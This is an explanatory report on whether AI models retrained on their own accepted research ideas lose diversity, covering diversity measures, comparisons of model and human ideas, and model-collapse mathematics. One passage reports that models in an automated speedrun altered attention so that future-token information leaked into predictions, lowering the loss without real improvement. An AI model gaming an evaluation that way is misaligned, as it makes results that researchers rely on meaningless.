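# Loss of research diversity when AI models train on their own accepted ideas

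## How the loop works and how research diversity is measured

Language models can propose research ideas, and software can now test many of those ideas without human help. In a self-training loop, developers train a model on its own ideas that passed the test, have it generate new ones, and repeat. A model that learns from its successes should propose better ideas, but it may also propose fewer kinds of idea. Each round of training pushes the model toward the ideas accepted in the last round, so good lines of work outside that range may never be tried.

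The idea generator is the model that proposes ideas. The filter is the experiment, formal checker, model acting as reviewer, or person that determines which ideas are accepted. A round is one pass through the loop. A method family is a group of ideas that share one underlying approach, even if they are worded differently.

The loop is one part of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers on the subject and found that nearly all study a bounded form, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard. They list loss of diversity among the typical failures of loops whose standard is weak.

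### One round, step by step

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a set quality in the shortest time. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned it into a test bed for automated research in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their generator is given the code of a baseline training recipe and proposes an idea for improving it in plain language, such as swapping one normalisation layer for another. A language model then drafts ten code edits in parallel, gets up to two chances to repair any that do not fit the codebase, and passes on the first that fits. The modified recipe trains for 25 minutes. Its score is the validation loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts text it has not seen. An idea beats the baseline if its loss is below 3.255, the loss of the unmodified recipe.

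To close the loop, developers collect the winning ideas and fine-tune the generator on them. Each training example pairs the original request with a winning idea. Training raises the probability that the generator assigns to that idea's text and, to a lesser degree, to similar text, so more of its later answers resemble the winners. Si and colleagues did not take this step. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) took a version of it in *REI*, fine-tuning a generator on successful changes from the speedrun's public history. Outside contributors had submitted those changes, so they count as reference data, meaning training data from outside the loop. Training on the generator's own winners instead would complete the loop.

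### Weights, rewards and memories

Developers can also skip the dataset of winners and reward the generator directly, through reinforcement learning. Both groups used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the generator writes a group of ideas in answer to one prompt. Each idea *i* earns a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and its training signal is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*) / *s*,

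where *r̄* is the group's average reward and *s* its standard deviation. Training makes ideas with a positive *A* more likely and ideas with a negative *A* less likely. Failures count here, whereas fine-tuning on winners simply leaves them out.

Si and colleagues set the reward to 1 divided by the validation loss, or to zero when the code failed to run. The baseline recipe had a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best recipe that any of their searches found had a loss of 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. Compared with the baseline, a crash therefore lowers the reward by 0.307, while the best recipe raises it by only 0.011. A generator trained on these rewards has far more to gain from ideas that reliably run than from ideas that work unusually well.

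Zou and colleagues replaced the experiment at this stage with a verifier, a model that predicts from past successes and failures how much a change will help. They rewarded the generator according to the verifier's scores. This uses far fewer resources, but the reward then depends on a second learned model's predictions instead of experimental results.

In a third arrangement, the weights never change, and the system only keeps accepted ideas in a memory or a prompt. Si and colleagues ran a search of this kind. For part of each batch, they prompted a model with a list of earlier winners and requested variants that combine their strengths. For the rest, they gave it a random sample of earlier ideas and requested something completely different. The two parts began equal, and the share of variants grew. Within ten rounds, the search cut the time to the speedrun's target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7,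 though human contestants had already reached about 2.1. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system built to carry a project from idea to finished paper. The AI Scientist grows an archive of research directions in a similar way, and also rejects any idea too close to the published literature.

A memory can narrow the ideas a model generates from it. One model in the search by Si and colleagues, working on a different problem, found early on that a simpler algorithm beat the baseline, and it built on that finding in every later round. Developers can return the generator to its starting state by clearing the prompt or deleting the archive, but changes to the weights remain after such a reset. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between improvement that accumulates outside a model's weights and improvement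 that persists in them. The self-training loop proper changes the weights, by fine-tuning or by reward.

### How a loop might narrow

The suspected chain starts before any retraining, because a model given the same request many times tends to return to a few answers. A finite batch of the generator's ideas will miss some of its rare directions, and training on that batch makes them rarer. The filter then adds its own bias. Zou and colleagues give an example from recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for a user. A change to the loss formula can improve an offline score quickly, while modelling a user's several separate interests may gain less at first and more over continued work. A filter based on the immediate score keeps choosing the loss changes. The retrained generator begins the next round with more of its probability on the favoured directions, and the cycle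 repeats.

The last step turns a one-off loss into a feedback loop, and this doesn't require a biased filter. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems with many correct answers, where a checker gives every correct answer the same reward. An answer with a small early lead is sampled more often, so it gets more reinforcement and is then sampled even more often. Rare answers are hardly ever sampled, and an answer that isn't sampled gets no training signal, which makes the process hard to reverse.

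Support for these links is uneven. Researchers can sample a model's ideas to see how narrow they are, and they can audit a filter on its own. Testing the whole chain requires retraining a model on research ideas over several rounds and measuring variety at each round, which few experiments do. Much of the argument for the loop therefore combines results from separate studies.

Some narrowing is harmless, such as when a generator stops proposing methods that never work. Narrowing becomes a problem when the filter's criteria don't match the real value of an idea, and the size of that mismatch depends on the field.

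### Proof checkers and research filters

Theorem proving has the most reliable filter, a proof checker, which is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. An accepted proof is correct unless the checker has a bug, though the formal statement may not express what the mathematician meant. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can drive self-improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals.

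But the checker does not test whether a theorem was worth proving, so a loop could fill its training data with theorems that are true but trivial. Chen and colleagues treat "choosing what deserves evaluation at all" as a separate problem that a better verifier does not solve.

In most other research, correctness is uncertain as well. Running the experiment is the strongest test available, but it can still mislead. During early development, Si and colleagues several times caught models changing the attention mechanism so that information about future words leaked into the prediction. This lowers the loss but is worthless as research, and they had to rewrite the evaluation to block it. They also warn that ideas that win in a small training run may not carry over to a larger one. Results also depend on which model writes the code. On one of their two problems, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas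 produced a valid result when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. If failed runs score zero, a change of code writer can therefore halve the share of ideas that appear to work.

Where no experiment settles the matter, a reviewer acts as the filter. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer and compared its verdicts with real conference decisions. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so that guessing scores 0.5. The automated reviewer scored 0.69 on papers that might have been in its training data and 0.66 on newer ones. Human reviewers scored 0.66 in a study of how consistently they judge submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Yamada and colleagues take this as evidence that their reviewer performs about as well as people, which is fair,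 but human performance is a low standard here. The two kinds of reviewer also made opposite errors. On the newer papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted. For human reviewers, the figures were 17% and 52%.

Verifier fidelity is a common measure of how well a filter's scores agree with the true outcome. Zou and colleagues define it as the share of pairs of past changes that the verifier puts in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. They trained generators against verifiers with fidelities of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.83, the best of which got about one pair in six wrong. They take the true outcome to be the measured speed-up from one change, which leaves out what the change might have led to.

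### Counting kinds of idea

A measure of variety based on wording will count some identical methods as different and some different methods as similar. For example, one proposal for the speedrun might be "Average the weights of recent checkpoints, counting the latest most, and evaluate the average", and another might be "Keep a slowly updated shadow copy of the parameters and validate on that". They share almost no important words, but both describe an exponential moving average of the model's weights. In contrast, "apply weight decay to the embedding layer" and "apply layer normalisation to the embedding layer" share nearly all their words, but the first changes how the optimizer works and the second changes the architecture. These errors matter in practice because Zou and colleagues found that a generator's wording can stay varied while its methods converge.

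The simplest measure is the duplicate rate, the share of ideas in a batch that are very similar to another idea. A model converts each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst then compares the embeddings using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and counts an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to another idea exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. The duplicate rate detects a generator that repeats itself, but it depends on the threshold, and it can be zero even when every idea is a variation on one approach.

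Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measure breadth as the mean cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) over all pairs of ideas in a research area, which requires no threshold. Wording and subject matter can make up most of this distance, so a large change in method may have little effect on breadth. Suppose two ideas from the same method family are 0.6 apart and two from different families are 0.7 apart. Eight ideas split evenly among four families then have a breadth of 0.686. If one family has five of the eight and the other three have one each, breadth falls only to 0.664.

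Tang and Yang also measure how far each idea lies from the average embedding of the five papers the generator started from. This distance differs from breadth, since a batch of ideas can spread out in all directions and still stay close to that average.

The other approach is to sort the ideas into method families and measure each family's share. For the speedrun, Zou and colleagues use five families: system-level code, optimizer, architecture, attention and loss. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the batch in family *k*, category entropy is −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>k</sub>*, and the effective number of families is 1 / Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*². Zou and colleagues draw eight ideas per prompt, so the table gives both measures for four ways of dividing eight ideas among families.

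| Split of eight ideas | Number of families | Top-family share | Category entropy (bits) | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 4 | 25% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 5-1-1-1 | 4 | 62.5% | 1.55 | 2.3 |
| 4-1-1-1-1 | 5 | 50% | 2.00 | 3.2 |
| 4-4 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 |

For the 5-1-1-1 split, the squared shares are 0.391 for the large family and 0.016 for each small one. The four squares add up to 0.4375, and 1 divided by that is about 2.3, so the batch is about as varied as one spread evenly over 2.3 families.

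Each column fails to reflect some differences between the splits. The number of families is the same for the even split and the 5-1-1-1 split because a family with one idea counts as much as a large one. The top-family share is 50% for both of the last two rows, but one has three more families than the other. Entropy gives rare families substantial weight, so the 4-1-1-1-1 split has the same entropy as the even split, although half of its ideas come from one family. The effective number, by contrast, depends mostly on the large families, so it barely changes when a loop loses its rarest ones.

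Eight ideas are also a small sample. The sum of squared shares is the chance that two draws from the batch, with replacement, belong to the same family. d'Aliberti and colleagues estimate this chance for the model that generated the batch, so they leave out pairs that match an idea with itself. The even split has 28 remaining pairs, and 4 of them match, or 1 in 7. This implies an effective number of 7, where the table has 4. The gap shows that eight ideas give only a rough estimate, so it is better to average over many prompts.

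Their other precaution is to measure variety only among correct answers, separately from how often the model is right. A plain count of distinct correct answers rises with accuracy, so it can grow even while the model's preferences narrow. Counting the families among a loop's accepted ideas has the same problem, because a generator whose ideas pass the filter more often will have more accepted ideas to count.

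All the family measures depend on who defines the families and how finely. With five categories, the true effective number cannot exceed 5, and plain weight decay and a wholly new optimizer fall into the same category. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks where a program decides whether two answers are the same. In one task, for example, two pieces of code count as one solution if they return the same outputs. No such program exists for research ideas, so a person or a language model has to assign the labels, and the count depends on that judge. Zou and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by comparing two generators that they had trained differently. The generators' top-family shares differed by 29 percentage points under the original labels, by 17 points when a crude text classifier relabelled the same ideas, and by 12 with keyword rules. The same generator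 had the higher share each time, but the size of the gap changed, so figures from studies with different labels are hard to compare.

More varied ideas are not necessarily better, as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out about their own counts. One way to take quality into account is to check whether a batch of ideas covers the directions that people later took. Tang and Yang define a field's frontier as the most frequent tenth of the keywords in the following year's human papers, and report the share of those keywords that also appear in the pooled AI ideas. Zou and colleagues use a stricter version. Given the state of a codebase, they check how many of the families behind contributors' later changes appear among the generator's eight proposals.

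These scores reward agreement with the crowd. In one case that Zou and colleagues describe, several models each proposed eight changes, all to attention, and still scored a hit because the accepted change happened to involve attention. It is harder to detect the opposite error, in which a generator gets no credit for a sound direction that nobody pursued.

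## Studies of the ideas models propose before any retraining

A filter can accept only ideas the model proposes, so the variety of a model's first ideas limits what a self-training loop can explore from the start. Several groups have measured that variety by asking models for ideas in bulk and comparing them with human ones. None of them retrained a model on its own output, so they measured the variety a loop would start with but not how quickly it would shrink.

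### Repetition within one model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in research on prompting language models, such as factuality and coding. Each request included ten papers on the topic, the titles of all earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat them. The researchers then removed duplicates, counting two ideas as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.8, a threshold they chose by reading sample pairs. About 5% of the ideas remained.

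The instruction did not prevent repetition, but the 5% is hard to interpret on its own. Any source with a limited range looks more repetitive as the sample grows, because each new idea has more earlier ones to resemble. The study also had no human figure for comparison, since its 49 human participants wrote one idea each. In the same study, 79 expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the model's best ideas as more novel than the human ones. The two results are compatible, because a reviewer who reads one of twenty near-copies does not know about the other nineteen.

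### Model ideas and published papers

Tang and Yang made a much larger comparison with human work. They grouped papers from 12 fields into research areas by shared references and kept 155 areas. From these they drew sets of five related papers, called seed papers, then gave a model the titles and abstracts and asked it for a new idea.

The researchers asked models for ideas in five ways. The simplest was a single prompt. The other four were agent frameworks, software that leads a model through several steps and lets it search for earlier papers. The AI Scientist framework revises an idea over five rounds. ResearchAgent works out a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, and scores each. Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist enters competing hypotheses in a tournament. All five methods included instructions to produce novel ideas,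 and one called for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Five models using these methods produced 219,655 usable ideas.

The table gives results for all the ideas, and separately for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study. The human comparison is the seed papers for breadth, and later papers that cite at least one seed for the other measures.

| Measure | All AI ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4 ideas | Human papers for the GPT-5.4 subset |
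|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Next-year frontier keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

The frontier figures for GPT-5.4 are low because its sample was small. Tang and Yang ran it on only 2,400 inputs, all from 2022, and a smaller pool of ideas contains fewer keywords. Only the gap between a model and its own human baseline is therefore informative.

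The citation score is the weakest of the four measures. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang averaged the citations of the 20 human papers closest to each idea. When they tested this estimate on human papers, it had a correlation of only 0.155 with their real citation records. The overall AI figure of 0.387 is also lower than the figure for each of the five methods (0.411 to 0.427), which is odd for an average.

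The breadth result is more consistent. AI ideas had lower breadth than human papers for all five methods, all five models, and 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, the remaining field, AI ideas scored 0.008 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even there, they stayed closer to their seed papers than later human work did, and their coverage of the next year's frontier keywords was 10 percentage points lower.

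### Testing the comparison

The distance result probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Each AI idea had to be based on five abstracts, and Tang and Yang measured its distance from the average of those same five. A human follow-on paper only had to cite one of them, perhaps in passing. A researcher who had to write a proposal from the same five abstracts might also have stayed close to their average. The differences between methods support this reading. Ideas from the single prompt, which gave the model only the five abstracts, had a distance of 0.265, while those from the four frameworks with a search tool had distances of 0.313 to 0.382.

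Publication also affects which human ideas are in the comparison. Researchers abandon projects that turn out to repeat known work, and referees reject others, whereas the AI sample includes every output that contained a usable idea. This makes human papers look more varied than the ideas people first had. Referees may also turn away unusual work, which would make the papers look less varied, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. A developer building a loop can largely ignore this problem, because the filter receives the generator's raw output, which is what Tang and Yang sampled.

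The breadth gap of 0.045 is hard to interpret as a difference in methods. In the earlier example of eight ideas, breadth was 0.686 when the ideas were split evenly among four families and 0.643 when six were in one family and two in another. A fall of about 0.045 could therefore mean that half the families have vanished, or that the AI ideas cover slightly fewer subjects within each area. Before computing the embeddings, Tang and Yang had a model summarise every paper and every idea as a research question and a method. This removes differences in writing style, but it puts everything into one model's vocabulary.

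Four of the five models tested were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas. This result comes from one model and one year's papers, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so it is weak evidence about whether current systems produce more or less varied ideas.

### The kinds of idea models favour

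*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) avoided some of these problems by sorting ideas into categories and giving models roughly the same starting point as the human authors. The study used 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model identified four to eight earlier studies that each paper's central idea probably grew out of. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then proposed an idea from the titles and abstracts of those studies.

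GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, gave every human and AI idea two labels, one for its motivation and one for its method. Each label had seven options, and those for motivation included an unexplained result and a risk of failure. The motivation that two lines of work were disconnected and needed to be connected accounted for 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. The method models over-used most was synthesis, or combining existing approaches, which accounted for 22.5% to 38.7% of their ideas, compared with 5.1% of human ideas.

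With seven categories, entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits. The entropy of motivations was 2.60 bits for people and between 1.54 and 2.13 bits for models. The gap was smaller for methods, at 2.58 bits for people and between 2.03 and 2.47 bits for models.

One of Tang and Yang's seed sets contained five papers on neural networks for graphs, which are data made of linked items. One paper used random walks along the links, and another used a technique called polynomial attention. From this set, the single prompt produced "PolyWalker", which uses polynomial attention in place of the component that processes random walks. ResearchAgent produced "PolyWalk-LR", which combines random walks and polynomial attention with two other ingredients. Co-Scientist's "AdaptiveWalk-GNN" also combines random walks with a polynomial technique. Each proposal is plausible by itself, and a reviewer could easily accept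 all three.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan also summarized each idea in one sentence and extracted the main verb. For two models they studied in detail, the verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of ideas, compared with 2.35% of human researchers' ideas. Human researchers more often proposed to "replace" a specific component, in 9.1% of their ideas compared with 0.9% of the models'.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this by telling models to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which invites an answer that connects them. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other prompts, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The human authors also knew far more than a handful of abstracts, an advantage the design could not remove. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers moved their ideas slightly further from the human distribution. The labels seem fairly reliable,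 since GPT-5.4-mini's labels agreed with those of two of the researchers on 150 test papers, with a kappa above 0.8 on both questions (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The bridging habit is not just a sign of a weak model. The labelling model scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, but their mix of motivations was far from the human mix. A filter that scores ideas one at a time would have no basis for rejecting them.

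Tang and Yang found a related imbalance. Only 10.5% of their AI-generated ideas had a research question absent from the five seed papers, while 90.4% used a new method. The 90.4% is unimpressive because almost any change of technique counts as new against five abstracts. The low share of new questions suggests that models mostly keep the questions they receive, so most of the variety in a retraining loop would have to come from methods.

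### Reasoning models and null hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, studied hypotheses in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review). From each one, a model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers removed background text that revealed the hypotheses, then had 26 models propose new ones. They sent five of these to the preprint's authors, who rated them for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

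In the title, "diverge" means that models' hypotheses for the same paper lie far apart in embedding space. "Negate" means that models propose null hypotheses, which are claims that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect.

Both claims are based on computer analysis of the texts, not on the scientists' ratings. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, and Bao and colleagues had deliberately chosen five that were easy to tell apart, so the ratings cannot show how varied a model's output is.

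That analysis found more mixed results on divergence than the paper's title suggests. The 19 ordinary chat models produced the most similar hypotheses of any group. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, produced a significantly wider range than chat models. Bao and colleagues say they cannot draw a robust conclusion about whether hypotheses from reasoning models or from people vary more. Their claim that AI fails to diverge therefore applies to chat models, with the five reasoning models a partial exception.

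Bao and colleagues found that human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses and that every model proposed them even less often, including two systems that could search the web. They identified null hypotheses with a trained classifier that agreed with its reference labels 99.5% of the time. They suggest that models see few examples because scientists seldom write up negative results. In a self-training loop, such rare ideas would be especially likely to be lost through sampling.

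Chen, Zhao and Cohan ran two models with reasoning switched on and off, and their results conflict with the apparent benefit of reasoning. With reasoning on, the share of bridging motivations rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and entropy fell for both. Their study is a cleaner test of reasoning itself because it kept the underlying model the same, while Bao and colleagues compared different models that may differ in other ways. But Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested only two models, and the two studies measured different things. A model could spread its hypotheses over more subjects and still justify nearly all of them with the same kind of argument.

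### Convergence between models

Collecting research ideas from several models seems to add only limited diversity to the starting pool. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models in the same research area were on average 0.570 apart, compared with 0.554 for AI ideas overall and 0.599 for human papers. Changing the model therefore closes about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. Changing the agent framework closes about as much, with an average distance of 0.572.

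Chen, Zhao and Cohan saw the same pattern among ideas that started from the same earlier studies. The ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a cosine similarity of 0.83, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen3-8B's and 0.78 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The two models come from different companies, but that doesn't seem to matter much. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company resemble each other more than they resemble competitors' models, possibly because companies now use similar training data and methods.

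There is also some evidence that models and people propose similar ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of two unpublished papers, six days and a budget of $3,000 for model use. The agents proposed directions that closely matched those of the human authors, so the range of initial ideas was not the obvious obstacle. Within ten hours, however, both agents had given up their most ambitious targets, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The authors rejected both resulting papers. The evidence is limited because the study had only two cases and did not measure variety, but it suggests that an agent can narrow its range of ideas during a single project, before any retraining.

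### Better products and less variety

The clearest evidence that quality and variety can move in opposite directions comes from product design. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas by MBA students with 200 from GPT-4 for a new product for college students that would cost $50 or less. The students wrote their ideas in 2021, before such models were widely available. GPT-4 produced half of its ideas from the same instructions as the students, and the other half after also seeing six ideas that had scored well in earlier classes. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and a separate panel rated novelty.

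| Source | Average purchase intent | Ideas among the best 40 | Average novelty | Average similarity between ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% | 0.221 |
| GPT-4, instructions only (100 ideas) | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% | 0.414 |
| GPT-4, with six past successes (100 ideas) | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% | 0.428 |

Writing style explains little of the difference in similarity. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the difference remained. They also reanalysed data from three earlier studies of creative tasks and found that AI ideas were less diverse in every comparison, though the difference was small for GPT-3, the oldest model.

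It is less clear that the missing variety was valuable. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median on both purchase intent and novelty. Much of what GPT-4 missed was unusual and unpopular. If purchase intent were a perfect measure of value, losing these ideas would do little harm. In research, though, an odd idea may need years of work before anyone can judge it.

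The size of the deficit also depends on the model. Among those tested later, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756 for breadth, close to the students' 0.773 and far above the original GPT-4's 0.585. Results for reasoning models again conflicted. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.752, but o3-mini had the lowest score, 0.495, and many of its ideas were desk organisers.

Ideas pooled from four companies' models were an average of 0.763 apart, statistically indistinguishable from the students' ideas. The four models averaged about 0.735 separately, so ideas from two different models must have been roughly 0.77 apart, about as far apart as the students' ideas. This contradicts the convergence found in research ideas. The task is one likely reason, since "a product for college students" leaves far more room for different ideas than five abstracts on one topic.

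Instructions can also reduce the deficit. Terwiesch and colleagues came close to human diversity with some prompts. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that simple prompts made solutions to design problems more original, but different models still produced similar output. Diversity fell sharply when Terwiesch and colleagues requested each idea in a fresh session, where the model could not see its earlier answers. Tang and Yang also generated each idea in a separate run, although their varied seed papers would have offset some of the effect.

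Of the tests in these studies, the GPT-4 prompt with six past successes comes closest to a round of the loop, because it resembles a system that keeps accepted ideas in memory. Compared with the plain instructions, it raised purchase intent by 3 percentage points, just short of statistical significance, and similarity by 0.014, which was just significant. Both changes are small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and the students. The six examples came from people, so they brought in some outside variety that a model learning only from its own successes would not have.

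## The mathematics of training on one's own filtered output

A generator that starts with a limited range of ideas can lose more of that range each time developers retrain it on its own output. This happens through sampling loss, when a finite training batch misses rare research directions by chance, and through selection, when the filter accepts some method families more often than others.

The arithmetic is simple if the generator is just a list of shares, one per research direction, and retraining makes those shares match the training batch exactly. Fine-tuning a language model never produces such an exact match. The worked figures here depend on these assumptions, so they are useful for comparing how quickly shares change but not for forecasting what a particular system will do.

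### Sampling loss

Suppose 0.1% of a generator's ideas come from one unusual direction, and developers retrain it on 1,000 of its ideas. The probability that none of the 1,000 comes from that direction is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens and the new generator copies the batch exactly, the direction is lost permanently.

Overall variety shrinks much more slowly. Take two random ideas from the retrained generator. With probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the training batch, both copy the same training example and so share a direction. Otherwise they copy two different examples, which were independent draws from the old generator. If *D* is the chance that two random ideas belong to different directions, its average value after one round is

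*D<sub>new</sub>* = (1 − 1/*n*) *D<sub>old</sub>*.

With 1,000 ideas per round, *D* falls by about 1% in ten rounds and takes 693 rounds to halve. Population geneticists use the same model for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population.

*D* falls slowly while rare directions disappear quickly. If the 0.1% direction survives the first round, it usually has only one or two copies and faces a similar risk in the next. The chance that it has disappeared by round ten is about 84%. An audit that tracked only the effective number of families, 1/(1 − *D*), would detect almost none of this loss.

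The value of *n* matters a great deal, and it counts only accepted ideas. In Si and colleagues' speedrun test bed, each idea takes 25 minutes to test, so 1,000 tests take 417 hours if they run one after another. If 5% of those ideas beat the baseline, the training batch has 50 ideas. A direction that makes up 0.1% of proposals will be absent from a batch of that size 95% of the time, assuming the filter accepts it at the average rate. With 50 accepted ideas per round, *D* falls by 18% in ten rounds.

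Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved the formula for a simplified language model that predicts the next word from the words before it. A model trained only on its predecessor's output always ends up with a single word for each context, which they call total collapse. The chance that a given word is the one that remains equals its starting share, so a 0.1% direction has a 0.1% chance of taking over. Their lower bound on the average time to total collapse is 1,000 rounds for four equal families and 1,000 ideas per round. A research loop of ten or twenty rounds is therefore very unlikely to lose a major family by chance alone.

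Assuming exact copying also overstates the loss of diversity. Suppose fine-tuning moves the generator only a fraction *f* of the way from its old shares to those of the batch. The average loss in *D* per round is then *f*²/*n* instead of 1/*n*. If *f* is 0.1, sampling loss is 100 times slower, and a direction missing from the batch keeps 90% of its share. Light fine-tuning of a large pretrained model is closer to this case than to the exact copying the theorem assumes.

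Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" and demonstrated the effect in OPT-125m, a small language model. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), they traced it to three kinds of error, which are sampling loss, a model's inability to represent its training data, and its failure to learn that data accurately. Their 2024 paper also includes a case that can be solved by hand, in which a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous one and its spread shrinks towards zero.

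Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat this kind of retraining as a random walk. Each round moves the model's parameters a small random step, larger when the sample is smaller, and the parameters have no tendency to return to their true values. In their 10,000 simulated runs, each round fitted a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous round's curve. After 100 rounds, about 10% of the runs had lost at least 95% of their original variance, and after 500 rounds more than 70% had. But in a few runs the variance grew greatly, reaching more than 10,000 times its starting value in the most extreme one. Developers usually run a loop once, so the typical run is more relevant to them than the average over all runs.

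### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that the damage comes from discarding the old data at each round. They proved for regression that if each model trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data generated so far, its expected test error stays bounded however many rounds there are (summarised in He, Xu and Cheng, 2025, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*). They saw the same pattern in experiments with language models and image generators.

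If every batch is the same size, the batch added in round *t* makes up only 1/(*t* + 1) of the pool. It moves the family shares by that fraction of what full replacement would, so the loss in *D* is 1/(*t* + 1)² as large. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.645, so with 1,000 ideas per batch, *D* falls by at most about 0.06% over an unlimited number of rounds. Full replacement lowers it by 0.1% in every round.

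Seddik and colleagues simulated models trained on output from only the last few generations and found that this delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When they instead drew the training data at random from all earlier generations, including the real data, only one of 100 runs collapsed to a single word in 500 generations, even though each generation trained on just ten samples.

Developers can also generate larger batches each round. Xu and colleagues show that, in the random-walk account, the errors from successive rounds add up to a finite total only if the batch grows faster than in proportion to the round number, or faster than its square if each estimate is also biased in a constant direction. Doubling the batch every round is more than enough, and in their simplest example it limits the final squared error to twice that of a model fitted to the real data alone. But ten doublings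 multiply the number of ideas by 1,024, which is hard to manage when each idea needs an experiment. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training on mathematical reasoning. Performance mostly kept rising when batches grew, but rose and then fell when they stayed constant, even though a reward model filtered the data.

None of these schemes makes the generator better than its original data. He and colleagues compare unfiltered synthetic data to bootstrapping, the statistical technique of resampling a dataset, which cannot add information that the dataset lacks. In a research loop, an experiment or a proof checker does add information each round, which is the main reason to run the loop and also the source of selection.

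### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious all this is partly because they use one term for several things. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that the same results can count as collapse for one researcher and not for another. They want authors to state which kind of deterioration they are measuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) counts eight definitions in their survey and spells out six:

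- a rapid and severe loss of performance
- an error that grows without limit over the rounds
- variance that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how performance scales with the amount of data
- the disappearance or blurring of some of the kinds of output in the real data
- the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain

Only the third and fifth definitions describe narrowing. The bell-curve simulation meets the second because a few extreme runs drive up the average error, and the third because most runs lose their spread. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result concerns test error, so it bears more directly on the first two definitions than on the others. A bounded error is reassuring about quality, but a generator can drop a research direction with a 0.1% share and hardly change its average error.

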